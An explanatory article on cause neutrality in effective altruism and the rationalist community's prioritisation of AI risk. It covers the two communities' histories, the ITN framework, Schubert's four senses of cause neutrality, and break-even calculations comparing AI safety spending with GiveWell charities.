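# Cause neutrality in effective altruism and the rationalist focus on AI risk

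## Two communities and the question of what to work on

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. Some donate part of their income, and others choose a career with the same aim. The rationalist community is a looser network that grew around the website LessWrong and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. Its members try to reason more accurately, and many of them think that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Many people belong to both communities.

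For more than a decade, people in and around these groups have argued about where altruistic money and work should go. They use "cause" or "cause area" to mean a broad problem, such as malaria, factory farming or the dangers of AI. Effective altruists have spread their resources over several causes. Many rationalists, and some effective altruists, think AI matters so much more than the other causes that spreading resources is a mistake.

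### How effective altruism began

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer published "Famine, Affluence and Morality", in which he argued that anyone who would ruin a good suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond has the same reason to give up luxuries for children who are dying far away. According to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, arguments like this one later moved the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord to act. Ord worked out that the Fred Hollows Foundation could cure a person of blindness for about £24. If he earned a professor's salary and kept living like a student, he could pay for about 42,000 cures over his life. In November 2009 he, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think most cost-effective. Sixty-four people joined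 in the first year.

By then two employees of an American hedge fund, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had come to similar ideas through a practical problem. They wanted to give to charity and could not find out whether clean water, sanitation or bed nets against malaria would help the most people for the least money. In Wiblin and Harris's *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (2018), a podcast interview, Karnofsky recalled that foundations told them little and that charities often took the questions badly. The two men quit, raised start-up money from former colleagues and in 2007 founded GiveWell, which publishes detailed research on a short list of charities with strong evidence behind them. By 2018 donors were giving about $100 million a year on its recommendations, and GiveWell estimated that averting an infant's death cost a few thousand dollars.

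In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their careers. The new organization and Giving What We Can then needed a shared legal entity, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted to name it the Centre for Effective Altruism. The founders had not meant the public to use the name, but it caught on.

*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) divides effective altruism into an intellectual project of working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and a practical project of using the answers. "Good" means, as a first approximation, wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition includes no duty to give any particular amount, which 80 per cent of respondents preferred in a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders. It also names no cause, so someone who has looked hard at the options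 and concluded that AI outranks everything else fits it as well as someone who buys bed nets. Neither side can therefore settle the dispute by appealing to the definition.

The movement's largest funder also came out of GiveWell. A few years after founding GiveWell, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away billions of dollars and had found as little guidance as Karnofsky and Hassenfeld had when they worked at a hedge fund. Their collaboration was named Open Philanthropy in 2014 and is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky told Wiblin that in some ways its philosophy was the opposite of GiveWell's, because GiveWell looks for proven programmes whose case it can explain in full online, while Open Philanthropy pursued risky projects with long time horizons. By 2018 it was funding criminal justice reform, farm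 animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and work on the risks of advanced AI. It divided its budget among several "worldviews", meaning sets of debatable moral and factual beliefs that favour one kind of giving over others.

### How LessWrong began

Yudkowsky was interested in AI before he started his community. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. He began to worry about its dangers later, though still years before LessWrong, and the institute then turned to managing them. Around 2001 he also ran a mailing list, where the other members' reasoning frustrated him. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he gave up on teaching them and worked directly on AI safety, but made less progress than he hoped. He then returned to teaching, this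 time to find and train new researchers by passing on the thinking skills that AI safety research requires. From November 2006 he wrote daily essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 those essays became the starting material for LessWrong, where anyone could post.

Yudkowsky was open about his motive for writing about rationality. In 2011 he said that research on AI could never compete for donations with a charity for sick kittens unless the audience already knew about ideas like scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a few victims as about a huge number. In his essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he described a "not-so-hidden agenda": many causes gain when people reason better, because it takes more rationality than usual to see the case for them. He gave atheism and marijuana legalisation as examples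 and called his own institute an unusually extreme one. In the preface to *Rationality*, the 2015 book of his collected essays, he wrote that he had meant to help people solve "big, difficult, important problems" and that neglecting everyday life had been a mistake.

The same double purpose survives today. LessWrong is a general forum about reasoning and decisions, but the team that runs it writes on the site's welcome page that the team's members mostly want to make powerful AI turn out well. The Center for Applied Rationality, which began in 2012 as a spin-off of MIRI to run workshops on clear thinking, narrowed its mission to AI safety in 2016. The order of events affects how much weight the community's worry about AI deserves. Yudkowsky held the belief first and then gathered people who found his way of thinking persuasive, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than the same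 agreement among people who had never read him. It is still some evidence, since they read the arguments and could have rejected them.

### The tools for comparing causes

Both communities think about doing good in terms that come from economics and decision theory.

The *expected value* of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose a donor can pay for operations that will certainly save 10 people, or for research that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 5,000. The research has an expected value of 50 lives, so a donor who goes by expected value pays for it, despite the 99% chance that it will save nobody. The choice depends heavily on the probability. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the research has an expected value of only 5 lives, and the same donor pays for the operations instead.

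*Marginal value* is the good that the next dollar or hour does, as distinct from the average over everything so far. A clinic may have vaccinated every child in its district at a very low cost per child. The average good per dollar is then high, but another thousand dollars for vaccine would do no good because no children are left to vaccinate. Before recommending a charity, GiveWell checks whether it could use more money effectively, which it calls "room for more funding".

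*Diminishing returns* means that each additional unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Suppose the first million dollars for bed nets goes to the villages with the most malaria and prevents 200 deaths, the second million prevents 100 and the third 50, while a million for some other programme would prevent 80. A donor with three million should put two into nets and one into the other programme. So even a donor who cares only about impact will often spread money, provided the sums are large enough to push returns down. Someone with a thousand dollars cannot lower returns noticeably and so has no such reason to split it. Anyone who thinks that even the largest funders should give everything to AI has to believe that the next dollar there still does more good than the first dollar anywhere else.

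Effective altruists combine these ideas in a test for causes, which usually goes by the initials ITN, for importance, tractability and neglectedness. In Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability*, an online reference page, the questions are how much better the world would be without the problem, how solvable the problem is, and how neglected it is. Ozy Brennan, a blogger from the rationalist community, stresses in Thing of Things' *Effective Altruism* that this only looks like a checklist and is really an equation. 80,000 Hours writes the factors as fractions, which *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the EA Forum, sets out in order to dispute them:

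- Scale = good done ÷ per cent of the problem solved
- Solvability = per cent of the problem solved ÷ per cent increase in resources
- Neglectedness = per cent increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra person)

Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value. For example, imagine that one disease causes the loss of a million years of healthy life annually and already receives $1 billion, while another causes the loss of 100,000 years and receives $10 million. If 1 per cent more money solves 0.1 per cent of either problem, an extra million dollars saves 100 years of healthy life when spent on the larger disease, where it raises funding by 0.1 per cent, and 1,000 years when spent on the smaller one, where it raises funding by 10 per cent. The same money does ten times as much good on the smaller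 problem, which is why effective altruists are often unmoved when someone points out that a problem is big. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* attributes 8 per cent of the world's ill-health to cancer and 2.7 per cent to malaria, but that difference only raises cancer's score for scale.

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider movement give neglectedness too much weight. A more general worry is that errors in the three factors multiply. Brennan notes that few people have real numbers for all three. 80,000 Hours used rough scores on a logarithmic scale, which can be added instead of multiplied. In its 2016 scores, a gap of two points meant a tenfold difference in promise. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, risks from AI came out over a thousand times more promising than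 health in poor countries, on 80,000 Hours' own baseline assumptions, which readers could vary in a quiz. If each of the three factors were off by a factor of ten in the same direction, that lead would be gone.

### The vocabulary of the long-term future

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered, but a permanent worldwide tyranny might be one even if nobody died when it began.

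*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. One source is a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the billions of happy lives that would be possible if humanity spread to other stars. If those lives count, an event that prevents them is far worse than the deaths it causes at the time. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought such ideas to general readers. Longtermism tends to raise the importance of existential risks, but people can fear extinction without being longtermists, since extinction would also kill everyone now alive.

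*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution or more, and *AI timelines* are estimates of when it will arrive. People usually state them as probabilities, such as a 20 per cent chance within five years and an even chance within fifteen. Someone with "short timelines" puts much of the probability on the next few years. Timelines affect which causes people choose because someone who expects the world to change beyond recognition in ten years may see less value in a programme that takes thirty years to produce results.

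### Shared people, money and places

The two communities share many members. Rob Bensinger, who arranged Yudkowsky's essays into book form, also gave MacAskill significant help in drafting the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of effective altruism, and Nate Soares of MIRI was among those who endorsed it. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 per cent had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, a share that had dropped to about 8 per cent by 2020. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 (about 22 per cent) called themselves effective altruists.

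The San Francisco Bay Area is home to both communities. MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality have their offices in Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy set up in San Francisco. When effective altruists held their first summit in the Bay Area in 2013, staff came from GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the two Berkeley organisations. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who has given money to rationalist institutions, was a keynote speaker alongside Singer and Karnofsky. Moskovitz has also supported groups in both communities. According to the EA Forum article, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) interested many effective altruists in AI safety. In that year's survey of the movement, MIRI was already the fourth most popular charity, behind three that GiveWell rated highly.

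Individuals and organisations do not always share the priorities associated with their community either. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, effective altruism's best-known evaluator of health charities, published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. As Berger (2024) wrote in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, he later changed his mind about how much weight global catastrophes deserve and brought Open Philanthropy to the same view. He left to keep working full-time on reducing risks from AI. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation, decided in 2025 to concentrate on AI. On the rationalist side, Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008 and rejected his picture of a single AI that suddenly overtakes everyone. Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, later wrote a book about clear thinking for general readers. Scott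 Alexander, probably the most widely read rationalist writer after Yudkowsky, takes the danger from AI very seriously, but he has also urged his readers to give a tenth of their income to effective charities of many kinds, and in 2023 he donated a kidney to a stranger.

People in either community may take either side of this dispute, and both sides claim to choose causes by impact. Those who favour an exclusive focus on AI think its lead over other causes is so large that no reasonable correction to the estimates would reverse it. Those who favour breadth reply that the estimates depend on guesses about unprecedented events, that well-informed people make very different guesses, and that funders and advisers should therefore hedge. Two donors might both think AI is the likeliest candidate for the most important cause, yet one would give it everything while the other would reserve half for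 malaria prevention and hen welfare.

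## What cause neutrality means

Both of those donors could fairly call themselves cause neutral. Effective altruists often describe cause neutrality as a key feature of their movement, but they have used the phrase to mean at least four things. In the working paper *Understanding cause-neutrality* (2017), the philosopher Stefan Schubert, then a researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism, named each meaning and its opposite.

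| Term | Meaning | Opposite | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-impartiality | Choosing causes by impartial estimates of impact | Cause-partiality | A donor who compares malaria, hens and AI before giving |
| Cause-agnosticism | Being uncertain how causes compare in impact | Cause-decidedness | A student who cannot tell whether pandemics or AI matter more |
| Cause-divergence | Putting resources into several specific causes at once | Cause-convergence | A foundation that pays for bed nets and AI safety research |
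| Cause-generality | Investing in something that can serve any cause | Cause-specificity | A conference for people who work on any problem |

Cause-impartiality is the most common meaning of "cause neutrality" and the one Schubert wants to keep. In a talk, also called *Understanding cause neutrality*, he argued that using the phrase for agnosticism or divergence is confusing. People still mix up the terms. When 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to AI in 2025, an EA Forum post, *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, described it as "once cause-agnostic". But 80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so it was not agnostic before the change. It had just covered more causes.

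Agnosticism is mainly uncertainty about which causes rank highest. A donor who is sure that AI comes first, pandemics second and malaria third is not agnostic, even if she has no idea how museums compare with opera houses. Generality comes in two forms. Money and staff with general skills can be moved between causes, while good habits of reasoning help every cause at once.

### Impartial about means, impartial about people

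Schubert also divides cause-impartiality into means-impartiality and moral impartiality. Means-impartiality is a willingness to use whatever best serves one's moral goals, whether a charity, a law or a piece of research. Moral impartiality is giving equal weight to everyone whose welfare counts. People who say "cause neutral" usually seem to mean both, though some may mean only the first.

Suppose a donor whose mother had dementia wants to fund dementia research, an example similar to one on the EA Forum's reference page on cause neutrality. If the donor values everyone's welfare equally, and dementia research is not the most effective way to help people, then cause neutrality rules out the gift, however much the illness means to the family. If the donor gives special weight to people with dementia, the gift may be the best choice by the donor's own values. This donor favors some people but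 may still choose impartially among ways of helping them.

That makes means-impartiality easy to claim, since anyone can redescribe an attachment as a value. The donor's behaviour is a better guide. A donor who wants above all to help people with dementia would move the money from research to home care if home care did them more good, while one who wants a laboratory with the family's name on it would not. Donors can also give out of attachment without claiming that the gift is effective. A commenter at the Stanford Social Innovation Review who donates to an old high school wrote that gifts like this are probably not effective and seem more like birthday presents for friends.

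Michelle Hutchinson (2016), in *Giving What We Can is Cause Neutral*, drew a similar distinction. She imagined donating to a campaign for same-sex weddings in Church of England churches because her younger sister could not marry in the parish church where the rest of the family had. She knew other gifts would help people more cheaply, so the donation would not be cause neutral. She treated neutrality as a matter of degree, so someone who would fund any Alzheimer's charity is more neutral than someone who would fund only one. She also said being neutral is different from valuing everything. Members of Giving What We Can disagree about whether to treat people in the far future like people alive today, and she did not think this made either group less neutral.

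The same disagreement arises over AI. Two people could agree on every fact about its dangers and still rank it differently, either because only one of them is a longtermist or because they have different attitudes to risk. Schubert uses "impact" loosely enough to cover both a donor who maximises expected value and one who puts extra weight on avoiding failure. The cautious donor may prefer bed nets to a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, though both donors are impartial about means.

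### Neutral people and neutral organisations

Hutchinson wrote her post because Giving What We Can called itself cause neutral but recommended only global poverty charities. Its pledge had also originally been limited to poverty. In October 2014, in *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge*, she proposed wording that would let members keep the pledge while donating to an animal charity if they thought it did more good. The organisation widened the pledge later that year but continued to research poverty charities.

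She gave three reasons for the focus on poverty. Almost everyone accepts that a life in Sierra Leone matters as much as a life in Britain, so poverty was a good subject for persuading newcomers to compare charities. The evidence for the best poverty charities was strong, which made donors less likely to become disillusioned and stop giving. Finally, the staff knew global health well, and people who gave away a tenth of their income could reasonably expect thorough research.

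In Schubert's vocabulary, the pledge was cause-general, because members could send their money anywhere, and the recommendations were cause-convergent. It is harder to say whether the choice of poverty was impartial. Hutchinson's reasons are mostly about impact, in the sense of getting more people to give more money for longer, but they do not show that poverty charities did more good per dollar than the alternatives. She claimed only that the field was broad enough to plausibly include the most effective programmes, which is a lower standard than members had promised to apply.

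One reader objected that, on Hutchinson's definition, an organisation could be cause neutral while being interested only in global health. Hutchinson accepted this, replying that if a current focus on one cause disqualified people, only those who worked on or donated to comparing causes would count as neutral. Her test is whether a person or organisation would switch if persuaded that something else did more good.

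She then distinguished people from the organisations they work for. Suppose ten friends compare malaria, factory farming, pandemics and AI, decide that AI matters most, and start an institute for AI safety. If they later came to think that pandemics mattered more, they might close the institute or find other people to run it instead of switching it to pandemics, because its staff know AI and its donors gave money for AI. The friends would be cause neutral even though their institute was not. The institute may do its job better because it works on only one cause. Whether people in AI safety are cause neutral therefore depends on how they chose the work and whether they would leave it if they came to think another cause mattered more.

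The Machine Intelligence Research Institute only partly fits this example. Its turn from speeding up AI to managing its dangers shows that Yudkowsky and his colleagues could admit a large mistake, but they kept working on AI. The turn is good evidence that they would change plans in response to an argument, but weak evidence that they would change causes.

### A neutral choice can end in one cause

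Suppose a foundation splits its budget equally among schools, cancer, opera, animal shelters and AI safety because it always has. The split looks even-handed, but the trustees have never compared the causes, so the foundation is cause-divergent without being cause-impartial. Open Philanthropy also funded several causes, but it did so on the basis of an explicit argument about uncertainty. A reader could not tell from the grants alone which funder had thought about how to divide its money.

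Cause neutrality does not require working on many causes, because a careful comparison can favor just one. Stefan Schubert made this point in a podcast interview, *Stefan Schubert on why it's a bad idea to break the rules* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). He thought people assumed that neutrality required many causes because effective altruism, unlike most movements, is cause neutral and also works on many causes. He said it could turn out that effective altruists should put all their resources into the best one. When Robert Wiblin asked whether the movement should work on fewer problems, Schubert called the idea "not implausible".

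A cause-neutral movement is more likely to converge on one cause if causes differ greatly in how much good a dollar does. If the next dollar does 10 units of good in one cause and 9 in another, a small correction to either estimate can reverse the order, and a large funder will soon push the first cause's returns below the second's. If the figures are 1,000 and 9, only a very large error or a very large budget would reverse it. Many effective altruists think the real differences are closer to the second case. Even so, an impartial movement will probably start out spread over several causes, because its members study different problems and find evidence for different answers. Whether they later converge depends on what they find.

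So "AI only" can be a cause-neutral conclusion. To dispute it, a critic has to show that the comparison was dishonest or reached the wrong result, and pointing out the lack of variety shows neither. The open disagreements are about the other three notions in Schubert's table: how sure anyone can be that AI comes first, whether to support other causes anyway, and whether to build things that serve every cause or only AI.

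People conflate these disagreements, but a donor can doubt the ranking of causes without having reason to spread money among them. Wiblin told Schubert that he almost never wants to be more than 80 per cent confident about a complex question. Suppose a donor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI work does ten times as much good per dollar as bed nets and a 20 per cent chance that it does nothing. AI work still does eight times as much good per dollar in expectation, so a donor who maximises expected value gives it everything.

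Uncertainty about which cause is best is a reason to spread donations when the donor learns something from giving. A donor can learn a lot about what money achieves in an unfamiliar cause from a first grant, but much less from the twentieth. A few small grants outside the favourite cause may therefore be worth making for the information alone. Schubert points out that a cause that is both very uncertain and potentially enormous, such as AI risk, may produce more useful information than any other. The argument from learning could therefore support concentrating on AI. But diminishing returns may lead a large funder with no doubts about AI to support other causes too.

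Someone who doubts the ranking of causes has reason to keep resources flexible, for example by recruiting able generalists and deciding later what they should work on. But generalists need retraining before they can do AI safety research, and that delay matters more the sooner advanced AI arrives. Two people who are equally unsure about the best cause may therefore disagree about whether to fund a general career guide, because one expects transformative AI within five years and the other within forty.

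### When a settled view becomes a bias

Wiblin said that the question of which cause is best seems so difficult that if he met someone with a confident answer, he would wonder whether they were overconfident or had a prior commitment to that cause. Schubert thought this was fair and replied that there is a continuum. He said that people should always be willing to change their minds, but that they can still think a particular cause is probably the most important.

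Anyone can claim to be willing to change causes. A person who compared causes honestly ten years ago and has not looked since behaves the same way as someone who favored AI from the start. Mjreard worries about something like this in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*. He describes people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety, as if they no longer needed the movement's ideas after being led to the right problem. He also accuses 80,000 Hours of treating the analysis as finished.

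Arden Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' website, denied Mjreard's charge. She wrote that every organisation needs a more immediate goal that stands in for doing good. Hers used to count career changes of many kinds and now tries to help people make advanced AI go well. To show that the thinking continues, she reported that its chief executive had recently spent several weeks comparing AI-enabled coups, the welfare of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment, meaning AI systems with harmful goals of their own. This answers only part of the charge, because these are all AI problems and Mjreard had also complained that people had stopped comparing AI with everything else. Koehler said she would love to see more research on that, and that it is hard to stay open enough to change course while staying focused enough to be effective.

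It is unreasonable to expect people to redo the whole comparison every month. Schubert accepts that, beyond some point, further efforts to remove bias are not worth making. How often people redo the comparison should depend on how quickly the relevant facts change. A comparison between two well-studied health programmes may hold for years, but comparisons that involve AI go out of date faster. In 2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that it found advanced AI by 2030 plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. People who focus on AI therefore have more reason than most to redo the comparison, even if they expect the new one to favour AI by a wider margin.

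The charge applies as much to people who spread their giving across several causes as to those who give to one. Schubert suggests that people can converge on one cause because of groupthink, and can diverge because some hang on to their favourites when the evidence favours something else.

The most useful evidence of cause neutrality would be a statement, made in advance, of what would change someone's mind. 80,000 Hours partly provided this in its 2025 announcement, which named new information about the likely path of AI, or about the organization's own ability to have an impact, as possible reasons to reconsider. It set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing the overall approach and planned to identify warning signs, but did not say how much slower AI would have to develop, or whether the staff would respond by changing causes or by changing tactics within AI. A fuller commitment might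 be to return half of the advisers to other problems if the staff's median forecast for advanced AI moved later than 2045.

Waiting to see whether an AI catastrophe happens is a poor way for a donor to decide whether to switch causes. If one happens, it is too late to switch, and a year without one is what most people who worry about AI would have predicted anyway. A condition about funding works better. The case for AI safety has always relied partly on how few resources it receives, so a donor could name the level of AI safety spending above which she would give her next thousand dollars to bed nets.

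Past behaviour can also be evidence of cause neutrality. Giving What We Can widened its pledge after an open discussion, and in 2026 its website lists global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Such a record is more convincing when the change went against what friends and funders wanted, since people also change causes to follow fashion.

Another sign of cause neutrality is holding every cause to the same standard. Toner (2014), in *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, argued that effective altruism asks a question, whereas movements such as feminism answer one. Schubert reads her as saying that what matters is an honest attempt at impartiality, since nobody fully achieves it. Fodor (2019), in *Effective altruism is an ideology, not (just) a question*, replied that the movement favours certain questions, theories and viewpoints from the start, and compared its argument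 for AI safety with similar arguments for causes it neglects. The same comparison is a fair test of anyone's neutrality. A donor who accepts a speculative argument about AI but asks for randomised trials before she will consider prison reform chose her cause before comparing the options.

Even a sincerely cause-neutral person may find it hard to act on a change of mind. Someone who has spent eight years learning about AI safety has skills that transfer poorly to work on malaria or hen welfare, and her salary and professional relationships depend on her current work. She might rightly conclude that malaria is now the better cause for a new graduate but that she would still do more good by staying in AI safety. In that case, staying would not be a sign of bias, and her advice to the graduate would be better evidence of whether she is cause-neutral.

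## The argument that AI risk outweighs every other cause

People who put AI ahead of every other cause usually grant that malaria, factory farming and pandemics are real problems and that money can reduce them. They argue that work on AI does more good, and their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone, or of permanently taking control of the world away from humanity.
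2. The loss would be greater than the loss from any other problem.
3. Extra money and work can lower the chance.
4. No other cause does as much good per extra dollar, or per extra year of someone's career.

Someone who accepts all four premises and maximises expected value should give everything to AI work, at least until the added money lowers its returns. The argument needs every premise. A donor can believe that AI will probably kill everyone and still fund bed nets if she thinks that nothing she could fund would change the odds. The argument also doesn't imply that bed nets are less valuable, unlike the claim that advanced AI would make other work pointless.

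Supporters of the argument disagree about whether the second premise should count losses to everyone who might ever live or only to people alive now.

### Counting everyone who could ever live

The larger count comes from Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Bostrom assumed that the supercluster holds about 10¹³ stars, that an advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind might take about 10¹⁷ operations per second. That gives room for 10³⁸ people at a time, or roughly 10³⁸ lives per century. For readers who doubt that computers could house people, Bostrom also calculated a total for ten billion ordinary humans around each star, which is 10²³. Even on this lower estimate, every second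 of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to develop technology faster. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody could realistically change the date of settlement by more than some decades, whereas extinction would lose all of those billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He argued that a standard utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing including that of people who do not exist yet, should therefore make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

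Bostrom thought that many non-utilitarians should agree. Someone who values friendship or noble character as well as happiness could still reach his conclusion, as long as they don't think one person's good counts for less because many others also live well, or that good loses much of its value by coming later.

Bostrom's paper does not single out AI. Applying its argument to AI requires two further claims, that AI is the largest existential risk and that people can do something about it. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost through delay, but EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that people who cite it now usually mean the value lost through extinction.

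### Counting only people alive now

Many people think they have no duty to bring future people into existence. On a "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway, and no one loses anything if humanity never settles other galaxies.

Bostrom also considered the case in which nobody now alive could live to enjoy the settled galaxies. Sudden extinction would then take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive at the time. He put this loss in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, which made existential risk a "very important but not completely dominating concern". Someone choosing a cause on this basis would have to work out where she could contribute most.

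In 2022 two writers argued that the risk to people alive today was enough to make the case. One was Scott Alexander, whose essay *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Anyone under about 50 could therefore die from it, along with everyone they know. Alexander asked why effective altruists introduced the subject by talking about people in the year 30,000, when AI might kill their listeners.

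Alexander also tried to build a case in which longtermists and other people would choose differently. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only present people would be indifferent, while a longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war. But he admitted that he had made up the guaranteed option to get this result, and he thought such choices almost never arise.

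Neel Nanda made the case in still fewer steps in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022). He set aside longtermism and argued that either of two claims could justify a career spent reducing such risks: that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, or that engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. He was sceptical of total utilitarianism and cared more about people alive today than about distant generations, but he worked full-time on AI safety. He compared this to the safety of bridges and planes, since people don't need a theory of expected value to want a plane's chance of crashing to be far below one in a thousand.

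Nanda's argument recommends work on pandemics as well as AI, so it doesn't support focusing only on AI. He also called it justifiable to agree about AI and still think that climate change, poverty or factory farming was a bigger problem. When a reader on the EA Forum objected that the pitch left out how people decide which experts are right, Nanda called this "a fair criticism". He replied that most people who write introductions to effective altruism want to recruit for existential risk anyway, and that his version was meant for them.

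MacAskill, whose book promotes longtermism, replied to Alexander in the comments. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he doubted that longtermists and people focused on the near future would keep agreeing about what to do. As work on existential risk gets more money, the best remaining projects may be worth funding only if you count future generations. He also thought much of the future's expected value could be lost without any deaths, if people controlled AI and then used it to lock in bad values.

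Bostrom argued that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that technology will let some people alive today live for perhaps billions of years, they have an enormous personal stake in a good future. They would want to avoid extinction, but they would also want the technology to arrive before they die, so a person-affecting view can favour faster AI. MacAskill worried that people who learn how much AI could do for them, and judge the danger small, would want it sooner.

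### How much risk reduction would beat bed nets

One version of the argument counts only people alive today. If a health charity saves a life for $5,000, then $100 million saves 20,000 lives. Preventing a certain extinction would save about 8.2 billion lives, and lowering the chance of extinction by some amount saves that fraction of those lives in expectation. Spending $100 million on AI risk therefore matches the charity if it lowers the chance of extinction by 20,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 2.4 in a million.

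The $5,000 figure is a round number. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives average costs per life saved between 2022 and 2024, and each average produces a slightly different threshold.

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $100 million | Cut in extinction risk that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 28,600 | 3.5 in a million |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 | 25,000 | 3.0 in a million |
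| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | 22,200 | 2.7 in a million |
| Bed nets | $5,500 | 18,200 | 2.2 in a million |

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) estimates that more than $1 billion in earlier commitments saved over 100,000 lives, or around $10,000 per life. That rough figure would halve the threshold to 1.2 in a million. The $1 billion may include programmes that mainly raise incomes, so $10,000 probably overstates the cost of saving a life. Uncertainty about health charities changes the threshold by a factor of about three, but uncertainty about what AI work achieves is much larger.

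Alexander did the same calculation in reverse. With a world population of seven billion, cutting the risk of apocalypse by one in a million is worth 7,000 lives, which he said would cost about $30 million to save through charities like those GiveWell recommends. He thought $30 million could probably lower the risk by much more than one in a million, but he gave no calculation and added that nobody can reliably calculate numbers so small.

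Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives in expectation, worth $410 billion at $5,000 per life. Suppose the world spent $10 billion on AI safety and this lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. It would save 8.2 million lives in expectation, at about $1,200 each, which is less than the cost per life of any programme in the table. If it lowered the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, each life would cost about $12,000, and the health programmes would save lives for less. Most people have no firm opinion about which of these two guesses is closer to the truth.

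Some corrections favour health charities. Most of the lives that GiveWell's charities save belong to young children, who might gain 60 years each, while Bostrom put the average loss from extinction at 40. Counting years instead of lives raises the risk reduction that AI work must achieve per $100 million to match bed nets from 2.4 to about 3.7 in a million. If a donor thinks campaigns for hens do ten times as much good per dollar as nets, the threshold in lives rises from 2.4 to 24 in a million. Counting future generations lowers the threshold by a much larger factor. If extinction would mean losing 10²³ people, it falls below one in a quintillion.

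### How likely the catastrophe is

The break-even calculation covers only how far money can lower the danger from AI. It includes no estimate of the danger itself, even though money cannot remove more risk than there is. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, $100 million has to remove about one part in 41,000 of that risk to break even. At 1 per cent the required share is one part in 4,100, which still sounds modest. At one in 10,000 it is one part in 41, and the argument looks much weaker.

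Estimates of the risk differ widely. For a magazine article, Ozy Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade. According to Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, their answers included 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. Brennan's own figure was about 1 per cent. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten over the next hundred years, against one in a thousand for nuclear weapons. Nanda's best guess in 2022 was 10 to 20 per cent within his lifetime. These figures cover different periods, and Ord's includes outcomes in which some people survive, so they are hard to compare directly.

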